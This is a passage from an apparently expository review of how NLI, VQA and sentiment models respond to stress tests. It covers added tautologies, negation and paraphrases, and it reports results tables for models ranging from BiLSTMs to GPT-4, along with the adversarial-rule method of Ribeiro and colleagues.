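The two tests can be compared directly because they change the same pairs in the same place. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was 70.5% on the original pairs, 53.3% with "and true is true" and 47.2% with "and false is not true". Adding a phrase without a negation word therefore produces about three quarters of the drop seen on the negation test. The remaining six points may not be due to "not" either, since the negated phrase is one word longer and also contains "false". A better control would be a phrase of the same length without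 a negation, such as "and true is always true".

*Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) criticizes the test as too narrow. Its only negation word is "not", so it can't detect whether a model also associates other words with contradiction. The paper introduces an extended version that covers more of these words but doesn't separate the effect of the negation from that of the extra text.

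### Retraining on one tautology

Naik and colleagues also tried data augmentation. They copied every training pair, added "and false is not true" to each copy, and retrained two models on the originals and the copies. They then tested both models with the same phrase and with a new one, "green is not red".

| Model | Original pairs | "False is not true", before retraining | "False is not true", after retraining | "Green is not red", after retraining |
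|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 51.4 | 68.9 | 49.0 |
| Nie and Bansal's encoder | 66.6 | 39.5 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

The scores on original pairs are also from after retraining. The BiLSTM recovered nearly all its lost accuracy on the phrase it had trained on, without getting worse on ordinary pairs. On the new phrase it scored 49.0%, slightly below its score on the old phrase before any retraining, even though the two phrases follow the same pattern and differ in only two words. The BiLSTM seems to have learned to ignore one particular string of words, whereas BiDAF, after training with AddSent, had at least learned something that worked for any distractor in the usual place.

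After retraining, Nie and Bansal's encoder gained about ten points on the trained phrase but fell 7.6 points from 74.2% on ordinary pairs. It did equally well with the trained phrase and "green is not red", so it may have learned something more general, but there is no score on "green is not red" from before retraining to confirm this.

Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) argue in *Beyond Leaderboards* that a stress test used only for evaluation shows what a model has learned from its training data, while one that comes with training examples can also show whether that design of model is able to learn the skill. By this reasoning, the BiLSTM's original failure came from its training data rather than its design, because it learned to disregard the phrase once it was trained on such examples. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) reports that a small number of examples closed the gap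 on word overlap and negation for two other models. Naik and colleagues argue, however, that people ignore such phrases without practice, and that a model should not need training on each one.

### Are the tautologies a fair test?

People don't normally write sentences like "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". Readers expect what they read to be relevant, so they may look for a hidden point in the added phrase, and training on normal sentences doesn't teach a model how to handle it. Naik and colleagues raise this objection and answer that annotators still chose the correct label for 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length mismatch pairs, which is similar to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Only two of 100 sampled sentences were ungrammatical, neither because of the tautology.

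This reply settles whether the answer key is right. If people lose little or nothing while the models lose 17 points on average, the models are at fault. But it doesn't show that the failure matters outside the test. The antonym, number and spelling tests contain things that occur in real text, so a low score on them is a direct warning. A low score on the tautology tests is a warning only if the same weakness also causes errors on natural sentences. The 100 mistakes that Naik and colleagues read are evidence that relying on shared words causes such errors. The evidence is weaker for negation, because the false contradictions in their sample didn't reappear in the test.

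### Pretrained models

Aspillaga and colleagues fine-tuned the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and ran all six tests. Three years later, in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. The last row gives the best score on each test among the 19 models, so its figures may come from different models.

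| System | Original pairs | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| Best of 19 models | about 91 | 89.1 | not given | 83.1 | 76.8 | 89.5 | 89.7 |

By 2020, length mismatch and spelling errors had almost stopped being a problem for models. Scores on antonyms improved greatly, and the best score in 2023 was about as high as the doubtful labels allow. This matches the results on Breaking NLI, where pretraining also supplied most of the missing word knowledge.

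The phrases added to the hypothesis remained much more damaging. On the negation test, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa lost between 29 and 31 points, whereas the BiLSTM had lost 19. Aspillaga and colleagues describe pretrained models as more robust than the older ones, but these models scored higher on the test only because they started from a higher level. Even the best of the 19 later models lost about 14 points.

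These models' errors are also harder to explain. On the negation test, about nine in ten of BERT's and XLNet's errors were entailments labelled neutral, as we would expect if the models relied on word overlap. RoBERTa mostly made the opposite error, labelling neutral pairs as entailment, on both the negation and the word overlap tests. If it relied on word overlap, adding words that don't occur in the premise should make this error rarer.

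XLNet also responded oddly to repetition. Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis between one and five times. Accuracy fell by about 20 points with one copy but rose again with more copies, almost to the original level. If the lower share of matching words caused the drop, five copies should lower accuracy more than one. Perhaps a long repetition is easier to recognize as filler than a single copy, which looks like part of the claim. Adding the copies to the premise had no effect, which explains why the length mismatch test had become easy.

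Better training data didn't solve the problem either. Gupta and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, a newer NLI dataset that they consider higher quality. The model became more robust on several other challenge sets, but its scores on the stress tests ranged from 43.2% to 82.5%, compared with 78.3% on ordinary WANLI pairs.

### Large language models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, ran a variant of the negation test on prompted models. They added one of six phrases, chosen at random, to the hypothesis in each of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs. Two of the six were the phrases that Naik and colleagues had used. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent with four kinds of prompt.

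| Prompt | Original pairs | With a negated phrase | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 85.6 | 54.3 | 31.3 |
| Three solved examples | 83.9 | 49.7 | 34.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 81.3 | 58.3 | 23.0 |
| Solved examples with reasoning | 83.0 | 67.3 | 15.7 |

With the plain instruction, GPT-4 lost as much as RoBERTa had. Written-out reasoning roughly halved the loss when the prompt also contained solved examples, but solved examples without reasoning slightly increased it. Google's Gemini-Pro fell from 76.2% to 53.1% with the plain instruction, but only from 72.7% to 65.2% with step-by-step reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fell by about 15 points with the plain instruction.

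Unlike the encoders of 2018, GPT-4 answered contradiction more often when the negated phrase was added. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that it associates negation words with that label. A related test partly supports them. GPT-4 scored 71.2% when five copies of a phrase without negation, such as "and red is red", were added to the end of the hypothesis. That is higher than its score with a single negated phrase under any of the four prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because XLNet's results show that five copies can do less harm than one.

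Two of the phrases are not tautologies, so the argument that the label stays the same doesn't apply to them. "And nothing comes from nothing" is a philosophical claim, and "and history never change" is ungrammatical and arguably false. If a model treated either phrase as false, the whole hypothesis would be false too, and contradiction would be a reasonable answer. The two phrases occur in about a third of the items, and the answer key gives a label other than contradiction for two thirds of those, or roughly 22% of the test. At worst, these items could account for about 19 of the 31 points that GPT-4 lost with the plain instruction, which would still leave a drop of about 12.

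Small prompted models did poorly even on unaltered pairs. Gupta and colleagues gave Mistral-7B eight solved examples in its prompt. It scored about 60% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs and between 37.9% and 76.2% on the stress tests, depending on the test.

No scores on the original six tests appear to exist for the leading models of 2026, but two recent studies are relevant to the weaknesses those tests target. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on MultiNLI. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B labeled 88.9% of the pairs correctly and GPT-4o 81.5%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then deleted every noun from the sentences, which makes many pairs difficult or impossible for a person to label. GPT-4o still got about 60% right.

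Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested whether the models were relying on cues or remembering the dataset. They had two other language models write hypotheses for sentences published after 1 September 2026, and volunteers checked the labels. Some of the new pairs imitate MultiNLI's style, and others avoid its known cues, such as negation words in contradictions. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the others. When they removed function words, which include many of these cues, the advantage reversed. Recent models therefore still seem to use the kind of cue the negation test was designed to expose, even on sentences they can't have memorized.

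*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes the opposite failure, where negation has too little effect on the answers of open-weight models. Asked to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a", these models often answer "bird". The word "cannot" does make "bird" less probable, but another mechanism that favors "bird" outweighs this effect. Switching off some of the attention components largely restored the expected preference.

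Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found that models tend toward a single answer when the input is damaged. When the nouns were removed, GPT-4o's most frequent answer rose from 38% to 65% of the pairs. They corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all pairs before choosing the highest, and GPT-4o's drop shrank from 28.2 to 20.9 points. The same effect may partly explain the false neutral answers of 2018. If so, the models lost some accuracy on the tautology tests because of a general shift toward one label, and they could tell the pairs apart better than their scores suggest.

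## Paraphrases that change verdicts on entailment

Unlike a swapped word or an added tautology, a paraphrase can change nearly every word in a sentence and their order, but the correct label should stay the same. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) give the premise "There were beads of perspiration on his brow", which entails both "Sweat built up upon his face" and "The sweat had built up on his face". A model that accepts one hypothesis and rejects the other is oversensitive, whereas *Breaking NLI* mostly exposed overstability.

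As with the added tautologies, the label is certain to hold only if the paraphrase is true in exactly the same situations as the original sentence. Few paraphrases meet that standard, so the results below depend heavily on who checked them and how.

### Rewriting a sentence to fit a template

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) built SCPN, a network that rewrites a sentence in a chosen grammatical structure. It needed a very large number of paraphrases to learn from, so they used back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back again. Their collection had more than 50 million pairs, each matching an English sentence from a Czech–English corpus with a translation program's English version of the Czech.

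Iyyer and colleagues had too many sentences to label their grammar by hand, so they used a parser, a program that works out how a sentence divides into phrases. For "She drove home", the parse splits the sentence into a noun phrase ("she") and a verb phrase ("drove home"), then splits the verb phrase further. In training, SCPN received one sentence of a paraphrase pair and the parse of the other, and learned to produce the other sentence. It therefore learned to keep the meaning of the sentence it received and take the structure from the parse.

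A full parse can run to hundreds of symbols, which is too much to ask of a user. Iyyer and colleagues reduced it to a template, the top two levels of the parse. The template for "She drove home" is just a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. But when they gave SCPN only a template, it often lost the meaning and wrote short, formulaic sentences. They solved this with a second network, so that rewriting a sentence takes four steps:

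1. Choose a template from the 20 most common in the training data.
2. The second network expands the template into a full parse, using the original sentence's parse as a guide.
3. SCPN writes a sentence from the original wording and the new parse.
4. A filter discards the result if it shares too few short runs of words with the original, or if the embeddings of the two whole sentences are not similar enough. (Other attacks measure closeness by the probability that translation systems assign to the rewording.)

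In one example, Iyyer and colleagues gave SCPN the sentence "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes". It wrote "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief" for a template that starts with a subordinate clause. For a template that strings together three noun phrases, a preposition and a verb phrase, it wrote "look at the time the thief comes", which they mark as a failure. Even the good paraphrase drops "seem". A casual reader might not mind, but the change can alter an entailment verdict, because a premise that someone will be a great thief supports conclusions that a premise that they seem to be one does not.

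### Attacking a classifier with ten rewordings

Iyyer and colleagues used SCPN against two classifiers, both recurrent networks with GloVe embeddings. One labelled entailment pairs from SICK, a dataset of short, simple sentences, and the other labelled sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. They rewrote each review sentence with ten randomly chosen templates, and rewrote only the first sentence of each SICK pair. For comparison, they took the ten most probable outputs of plain back-translation through Czech.

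They counted an example as broken if the classifier was right about the original and wrong about at least one rewording. To check validity, they sampled 100 successful attacks for each method and had three crowdworkers relabel each one. The fourth column shows how often the workers' label matched the original. The last column shows results for classifiers that Iyyer and colleagues retrained on the training data plus paraphrases of it.

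| Test items | Rewriting method | Broken (%) | Label still correct (%) | Broken after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8 | 77.7 | 19.8 |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4 | 81.0 | 11.2 |
| SST | SCPN | 41.8 | 77.1 | 31.4 |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2 | 68.1 | 20.0 |

SCPN broke more examples than back-translation because it changes sentence structure, while back-translation mostly swaps words and often keeps the original template. SCPN turned one review sentence, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The meaning is practically the same, but the classifier's answer changed from right to wrong. Other successes are less convincing. Where a reviewer had called a film's characters "very creatively constructed", SCPN wrote that they are "built from memory", which removes the praise, so a different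 answer is at least defensible.

Multiplying the broken rate by the validity rate gives a rough estimate of the share of examples broken by a valid paraphrase. For SICK, it is about 26% with SCPN and 17% with back-translation. SCPN still leads, but by less than in the raw broken rates, because a larger share of back-translation's attacks on SICK were valid. The true figures could be somewhat higher, since crowdworkers sometimes disagree with the dataset's labels on unaltered examples too, and Iyyer and colleagues don't report how often that happened here.

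### What the broken rate overstates

Crowdworkers also rated SCPN's output on 100 sentences from the back-translated collection. They judged 62.3% of the template-based rewordings to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not to be paraphrases at all. Back-translation did about as well, with 17.7% judged not to be paraphrases. These sentences had already passed the filter, so nearly one in five of the rewordings that pass it are not paraphrases. If the rate were similar on SICK, a pair with ten rewordings would include about two that don't mean the same as the original. SICK's sentences are simpler and may survive rewriting better, but the classifier still had many chances to be marked wrong for correctly noticing a change of meaning.

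The other problem, as with AddSent and CatAttack, is that the classifier has several chances to fail on each item. If only one of the ten rewordings of each broken SICK pair caused an error, a rewording picked at random would change a right answer to a wrong one in 3.4% of pairs. If all ten did, the figure would be 33.8%. The published number doesn't show where the true rate falls between these limits.

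Retraining reduced the number of broken examples in three of the four cases and left accuracy on ordinary test items nearly unchanged (from 82.1% to 82.7% on SICK with SCPN's paraphrases). Iyyer and colleagues point out that they used the same templates for training and testing, so the gain may not extend to other structures. Some of the added training examples may also have had the wrong label because the rewriting changed their meaning. If so, the drop in broken examples could partly reflect overstability.

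### Rewordings checked by people

Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, avoided both problems by using one rewording per test item and having people check every one. They started from the 2,400 test pairs of three early textual entailment challenges, RTE1 to RTE3, in which the only labels are "entailed" and "not entailed". A paraphrasing model wrote three versions of every premise and every hypothesis, 14,400 sentences in all. Most of them didn't last:

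- A filter meant to ensure varied wording left 2,449 sentences.
- Crowdworkers judged grammar and scored closeness of meaning from 0 to 100, which left 1,350.
- Combining these with the original pairs, and keeping only the best version of each sentence, gave 1,178 reworded pairs.
- Verma and colleagues then checked by hand whether the old label still held. They removed 52 pairs where it might not.

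Crowdworkers had accepted the rewordings in those 52 pairs, about 4% of cases, as close in meaning, but the changes still put the labels in doubt. In the example from Verma and colleagues, the security bill for a G8 summit "is expected to top $150 million" in the original premise and "will top" that amount in the reworded one. The label survives only because the hypothesis says the money will "probably" be spent.

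The final set has 1,126 reworded pairs. Only the premise is reworded in 402 of them, only the hypothesis in 602, and both in 122. Verma and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, counting its neutral and contradiction labels as "not entailed". They also asked GPT-3 for a yes or no answer without showing it any solved examples. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on reworded pairs | Answers that changed |
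|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | 54.0 | 54.7 | 15.3 |
| BiLSTM | 51.6 | 51.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.8 | 82.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 10.1 |

Rewording barely changed accuracy, and BERT improved slightly, but BERT changed its answer on 107 pairs. Because there are only two possible labels, we can use the accuracies before and after rewording to calculate that 51 of those answers went from right to wrong and 56 from wrong to right. For RoBERTa the numbers were 52 and 38, and for GPT-3 they were 67 and 47. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) criticizes average accuracy on general benchmarks for hiding such changes.

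Accuracy is enough for estimating how many of a thousand entailment questions a model will get right, since the wording of a test set hardly affects it. For anyone relying on one particular answer, how often paraphrasing changes the answer matters more, because another wording would reverse it about one time in ten or twelve. Verma and colleagues prefer this second measure, and argue that a model that understands a sentence should give the same answer to a paraphrase, even when that answer is wrong.

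RoBERTa changed 20.9% of its wrong answers after a rewording, compared with 5.5% of its right answers, which suggests that many of its errors were close calls. The 5.5% figure is the better one to compare with the broken rates above, because those count only right answers that became wrong. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed their answers more often when both sentences were reworded, by 3.6 to 5.0 percentage points, although this comparison rests on only 122 pairs.

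### Separating wording from reasoning

One rewording per problem can't show whether a model fails on every wording of the problem or only on some. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) collected about eight human-written rewordings for each of 1,000 problems. Most of the problems are defeasible NLI, where a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, a woman throws a bowling ball, and the hypothesis is that she gets a strike. The new fact, that the ball first falls in the gutter, makes the hypothesis less likely. Crowdworkers reworded only the new fact.

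Srikanth and colleagues measure consistency as the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model answers correctly, consistency is the average over all problems of

θ² + (1 − θ)²

Two models can have the same accuracy of 80% but differ in consistency. Suppose the first gets four out of five problems right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording. Its consistency is 1, and all its errors come from the problems themselves. If the second gets every problem right in exactly four out of five wordings, its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the lowest possible at that accuracy, and all its errors come from the wording. An ordinary test with one wording per problem gives both models the same score.

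On the problems derived from SNLI, RoBERTa-large had an accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 90.1%, after a correction for how Srikanth and colleagues selected the problems. This means that two wordings of the same problem led to one right and one wrong answer about 10% of the time. Wording accounts for nearly two fifths of the variance in whether the model was right. Consistency means little without accuracy. On another set, a model that only counts words and short phrases had a consistency of 100% but an accuracy of 52.4%, presumably because it always chose the same option.

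Srikanth and colleagues also had two models reword the same problems, and one of the researchers checked these versions by hand. RoBERTa was more consistent on the automatic rewordings than on the human ones in three of the four sets. People changed the words and structure more, partly because they could see the whole problem. Verma and colleagues used automatic rewordings, so their figure of 8 to 10% for pretrained models may be too low for the variety found in real writing. But the human rewordings are also looser. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" was an acceptable version of "The man got a discount", even though it adds the size of the discount and the coupon. A model that gets such a rewording wrong has not necessarily failed to recognize a paraphrase.

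### Models that contradict their own judgement

Arakelyan and colleagues used a language model to write five rewordings of each hypothesis, and kept a rewording only if the NLI model being tested predicted that it and the original entail each other. If the NLI model then gives the two hypotheses different labels for the same premise, its verdicts are inconsistent, regardless of which label is correct. Two annotators judged 99 of 100 sampled rewordings equivalent to the originals, a far better result than SCPN's. The method probably misses some failures, because it discards any paraphrase that the NLI model doesn't classify as equivalent.

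They tested six models that others had fine-tuned on MultiNLI, using only pairs that the model had labelled correctly. On average, at least one of the five rewordings changed the label for 12.9% of MultiNLI pairs and 16.5% of SNLI pairs. They call the first figure a "performance degradation" in their abstract, but it covers five attempts per pair, so the average loss for a single rewording must be between 2.6% and 12.9%. The 5.5% implied by Verma and colleagues' data for RoBERTa is within that range. Model size made little difference on MultiNLI, where labels changed for 13.8% of pairs with the smallest of three DeBERTa models and 11.5% with the largest.

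Most of the label changes were to or from neutral, which is a less drastic error than a switch between entailment and contradiction. Rewording changed the labels of 13.4% of MultiNLI entailments but turned only 2.8% into contradictions. It changed the labels of 11.2% of contradictions and turned 3.7% into entailments. Arakelyan and colleagues write that about half of the changes go to the opposite label, but this seems to be an effect of how they count. A neutral label has no opposite, so their stricter measure includes every change from neutral.

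Rates rose to between 41% and 49% on ANLI, a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool NLI models. The models were right on only 27 to 53% of the original ANLI pairs. Many of those right answers were probably lucky, so there is no reason to expect them to stay the same after a rewording.

### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Few published studies test newer models on reworded NLI pairs. This may be mainly because researchers now rarely use NLI to evaluate large language models, as Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues observe in *Lost in Inference*. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) states that these models still struggle to stay consistent across paraphrases, but it cites the studies by Verma and colleagues and by Srikanth and colleagues, in which the only prompted models were versions of GPT-3.

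*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) applies a software engineering method that checks whether two outputs are related as they should be, without needing to know the correct output. Here, a text and its paraphrase should get the same answer. In one case, GPT-4 correctly labelled a pair neutral, because the man in the premise might have been playing at home and not performing, but it answered entailment after a paraphrase.

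Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and 18% of them failed on average. That figure covers several tasks and 36 kinds of change, including paraphrasing, so it is not a failure rate for reworded NLI pairs. They examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. In most of the others, the altered text no longer meant the same thing or the expected relation didn't hold. These errors still occurred when a language model wrote the alterations.

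Two other studies reworded the prompt and not just the sentence pair. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), changes to a prompt's syntax lowered the entailment scores of Mixtral 8x7B by 31.1% but raised those of Gemma 7B by 9.1%. No type of rewording in that study was harder for every model. In *When LLMs Annotate*, Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana tried eight prompt variations on NLI in Farsi. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o were more stable than the open models. The order of premise and hypothesis had a marked effect, and neutral was the least stable label, consistent with the errors of the fine-tuned models above.

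No published study appears to measure how often rewording changes the answers of the leading models of 2026; only ordinary accuracy scores are available. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report that eight large language models labelled between 80% (GPT-4o) and 91% (Qwen3.8-27B) of unaltered RTE pairs correctly. GPT-3 had scored 80.9% on Verma and colleagues' original pairs, although the two sets are not identical. Current models still make errors on this task, and in 2023 wrong answers were the ones that changed most often when pairs were reworded.

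## Rewriting rules that change answers about texts and images

SCPN and similar programs reword each sentence separately, so a developer gets a long list of individual failures and little idea how to fix them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, turned such failures into short search-and-replace rules that cause errors on many inputs. One rule changes "What" to "Which" before a noun. They tested models for reading comprehension, visual question answering and sentiment analysis of film reviews.

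### Scoring a paraphrase

Let f be the model, x a sentence and x′ a paraphrase of it. Ribeiro and colleagues call x′ a semantically equivalent adversary (SEA) if it has the same meaning as x but gets a different answer from the model:

SEA(x, x′) = 1 if SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′), and 0 otherwise

SemEq is 1 when the two sentences mean the same thing. The method needs only the model's answers, not its internals. Ribeiro and colleagues used only inputs that the model had originally answered correctly, so every semantically equivalent adversary (SEA) in their experiments is also a flip, a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

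The hard part is deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the method uses back-translation to do this. One set of translation systems turns a sentence x into Portuguese and French, and another assigns a probability to each possible English translation x′ of the results. P(x′|x) is this probability combined over the two languages. Unnatural sentences get low probabilities because translation systems also learn what ordinary English looks like.

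These probabilities can't be compared between sentences, because all the versions of one sentence share a total of 1. Suppose a question has ten equally good wordings, counting the original, and each gets 0.1. Another question has no good alternative wording, so the original gets 0.9 and a poor paraphrase gets the remaining 0.1. The poor paraphrase then has the same probability as the good ones. Ribeiro and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

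S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

The good paraphrases now score 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, and the poor one scores 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11. Two sentences count as equivalent if their score is at least 0.0008, the cutoff that best separated the candidates crowdworkers judged equivalent from the rest. This is very lenient, since a paraphrase can pass even if the translation systems assign it a probability 1,250 times lower than that of the original wording.

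The program then tries paraphrases until the model's answer changes or the scores fall below the cutoff. A VQA model correctly answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?" It also answered "green" to the ungrammatical "How color is tray?" and to "What color is it?", which is a fair paraphrase only if the picture makes clear what "it" is.

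### From one paraphrase to a rule

The program finds general rules from individual changes, such as "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" Ribeiro and colleagues call each rule a semantically equivalent adversarial rule (SEAR).

1. Propose rules. The smallest change is What → Which. The program also proposes versions that include a neighboring word, such as What color → Which color, and versions that replace a word with a part-of-speech tag, a label for the kind of word. What NOUN → Which NOUN applies to any noun, so it also changes "What kind of floor is it?"
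2. Discard rules that often change the meaning. A rule survives only if at least 90% of the sentences it alters stay equivalent according to the score. What → Which fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"
3. Choose a small set of the remaining rules, because nobody wants to read hundreds of them.
4. Have a person reject any rule that doesn't preserve the meaning.

In the third step, the program looks for the set R of at most B rules that maximizes

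Σ max S(x, r(x)) × SEA(x, r(x))

where r(x) is the sentence x after applying rule r. The sum runs over all inputs x, and the maximum over the rules r in R. Each input therefore counts only once, however many rules change its answer, and counts for more if the altered sentence is close in meaning to the original.

Suppose B is 2 and all the scores are 1. Rule A flips the answers to questions 1 to 4, rule B flips 1 to 3, and rule C flips 5 and 6. The best pair is A and C, with a total of 6. Rule B flips more answers than rule C, but rule A already flips all of them. Checking every set quickly becomes impossible, as there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten rules from 1,000. The program instead works greedily, adding whichever rule raises the total most at each step. A rule never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller part of that set, and this property guarantees that the greedy method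 reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

### What the rules changed

The reading comprehension model was BiDAF. The VQA model chose among four answers to each question. The sentiment model was fastText, a simple classifier that averages the embeddings of words and two-word sequences. The last column gives the percentage of originally correct answers that flipped.

| Task | Rule | Altered example | Answer before and after | Flipped (%) |
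|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | ? → ?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km; more than 1,050,000 | 3 |
| Reading | What is → What's | What's the NASUWT? | Trade unions; Teachers in Wales | 2 |
| Reading | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal; wool | 1 |
| VQA | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which color is the jet? | gray; white | 3.9 |
| VQA | Who is → Who's | Who's holding the baby? | woman; man | 3.3 |
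| VQA | color → colour | What colour is the tray? | pink; green | 2.2 |
| Sentiment | is → was | Ray Charles was legendary. | positive; negative | 4 |
| Sentiment | movie → film | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | negative; positive | 2 |
| Sentiment | film → movie | Excellent movie! | positive; negative | 1 |

Several of these failures have an obvious source in the training data. All the VQA training questions began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", so the model had never seen one beginning with "which". Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that "colour" causes errors because the questions were mostly collected from Americans. In the sentiment examples, "film" always pushes the answer toward positive and "movie" toward negative. The classifier had presumably learned a slight association between these words and the ratings in its training reviews, which was enough to outweigh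 "excellent".

The percentages don't show how often a rule applies, as Allen Nie (2019) points out in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a blog post about the paper. If only 2.2% of the questions contain the word "color", the rule that respells it would make the model fail every time it applies.

Flip rates also don't show how much accuracy falls, because they leave out wrong answers that became right. The VQA model answered 55.6% of the original questions correctly, so a flip rate of 3.9% amounts to about 2.2% of all questions. The rule may also have corrected some of the model's answers to the other 44.4%, as rewording did in the test by Verma and colleagues. In reading comprehension, some flips are only partial errors. Shortening "What has" to "What's" in one question changed BiDAF's answer from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to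 "teacher misconduct", which would still earn an F1 of 0.57.

### People against the program

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the program with people in two experiments on VQA and sentiment analysis. The first tested single paraphrases of 100 inputs per task that the model had answered correctly. Three crowdworkers had ten attempts each to reword every input so that the model's answer changed. They saw the model's answer after each attempt, then chose their successful paraphrase that was closest in meaning to the original. The program's entry was its highest-scoring SEA. In a third condition, workers chose the closest of the program's top five. At least ten other people then rated each result's closeness in meaning from 1 to 5, and a median of 4 or more counted as a success. The success rates below are calculated from the published counts.

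| Who found the paraphrase | VQA (%) | Sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 25 |
| Program | 36 | 26 |
| Program, with people choosing from its top five | 45 | 33 |

The program did about as well as people, and the two together did clearly better. The score often ranks a faulty paraphrase first and a good one among the next four, where people can easily spot it.

People and the program also found different weaknesses. The program's successful rewordings changed an average of 6.2 characters in VQA and 9.0 in sentiment analysis, compared with 18.1 and 43.3 for people. For example, the program replaced "men" with "males" in "Where are the men?", while a person changed "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?" People could also use the picture, and one expanded "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?" A model that withstands the program's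 small edits may therefore still fail on human rewordings, which the VQA-Rephrasings dataset later collected in large numbers.

In the second experiment, 26 people who had taken at least a graduate course in machine learning or language processing wrote their own rules. They could test a rule on the validation data and see at once how many mistakes it caused, and they submitted up to ten rules per task. They then reviewed 20 of the program's rules for each task and accepted those they thought preserved the meaning. The comparison counted at most ten accepted rules.

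| | VQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers flipped by the experts' rules (%) | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers flipped by the accepted program rules (%) | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| Correct answers flipped by both sets together (%) | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing the program's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The program's rules changed three to five times as many answers as the experts' rules, and the experts spent less time reviewing them than writing their own. Writing such a rule is difficult because it has to preserve the meaning and also exploit a weakness in the model, and no one can guess that "Which" will be a problem without trying it. Only half of the experts tried to use part-of-speech tags for VQA.

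But without the expert review, more than half of the reported VQA rules would have been doubtful, a worse record than SCPN's. On average, experts accepted only 8.69 of the 20 VQA rules as meaning-preserving, although all 20 had passed the filter that requires 90% equivalence. They accepted 17.32 of the 20 sentiment rules. One rejected VQA rule drops "on" after a verb, which turns "What are the planes parked on?" into "What are the planes parked?" Another replaces "are" with "is".

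### Retraining on the rules

A rule is easier to act on than a list of bad paraphrases, because a developer can apply it to the whole training set. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, four for VQA and 16 for sentiment analysis, and retrained each model on the original data plus the altered copies. They then applied the same rules to validation items that the model answered correctly, and counted how many answers became wrong.

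The share of flipped answers fell from 12.6% to 1.4% in VQA and from 12.6% to 3.4% in sentiment analysis. The error rate on ordinary items changed little (44.4% to 45.7% in VQA, 22.1% to 21.3% in sentiment analysis), and Ribeiro and colleagues attribute these changes to chance.

They tested the repaired models only on the rules used in retraining. The validation questions were new to the models, so the models had not simply memorized altered questions, but a VQA model that has learned to handle "colour" may still fail on "grey". BiDAF had looked equally well repaired until Jia and Liang tested it on AddSentMod. Retraining with the "Which" rule probably did work as intended, because it added a common type of question that the training data had lacked.

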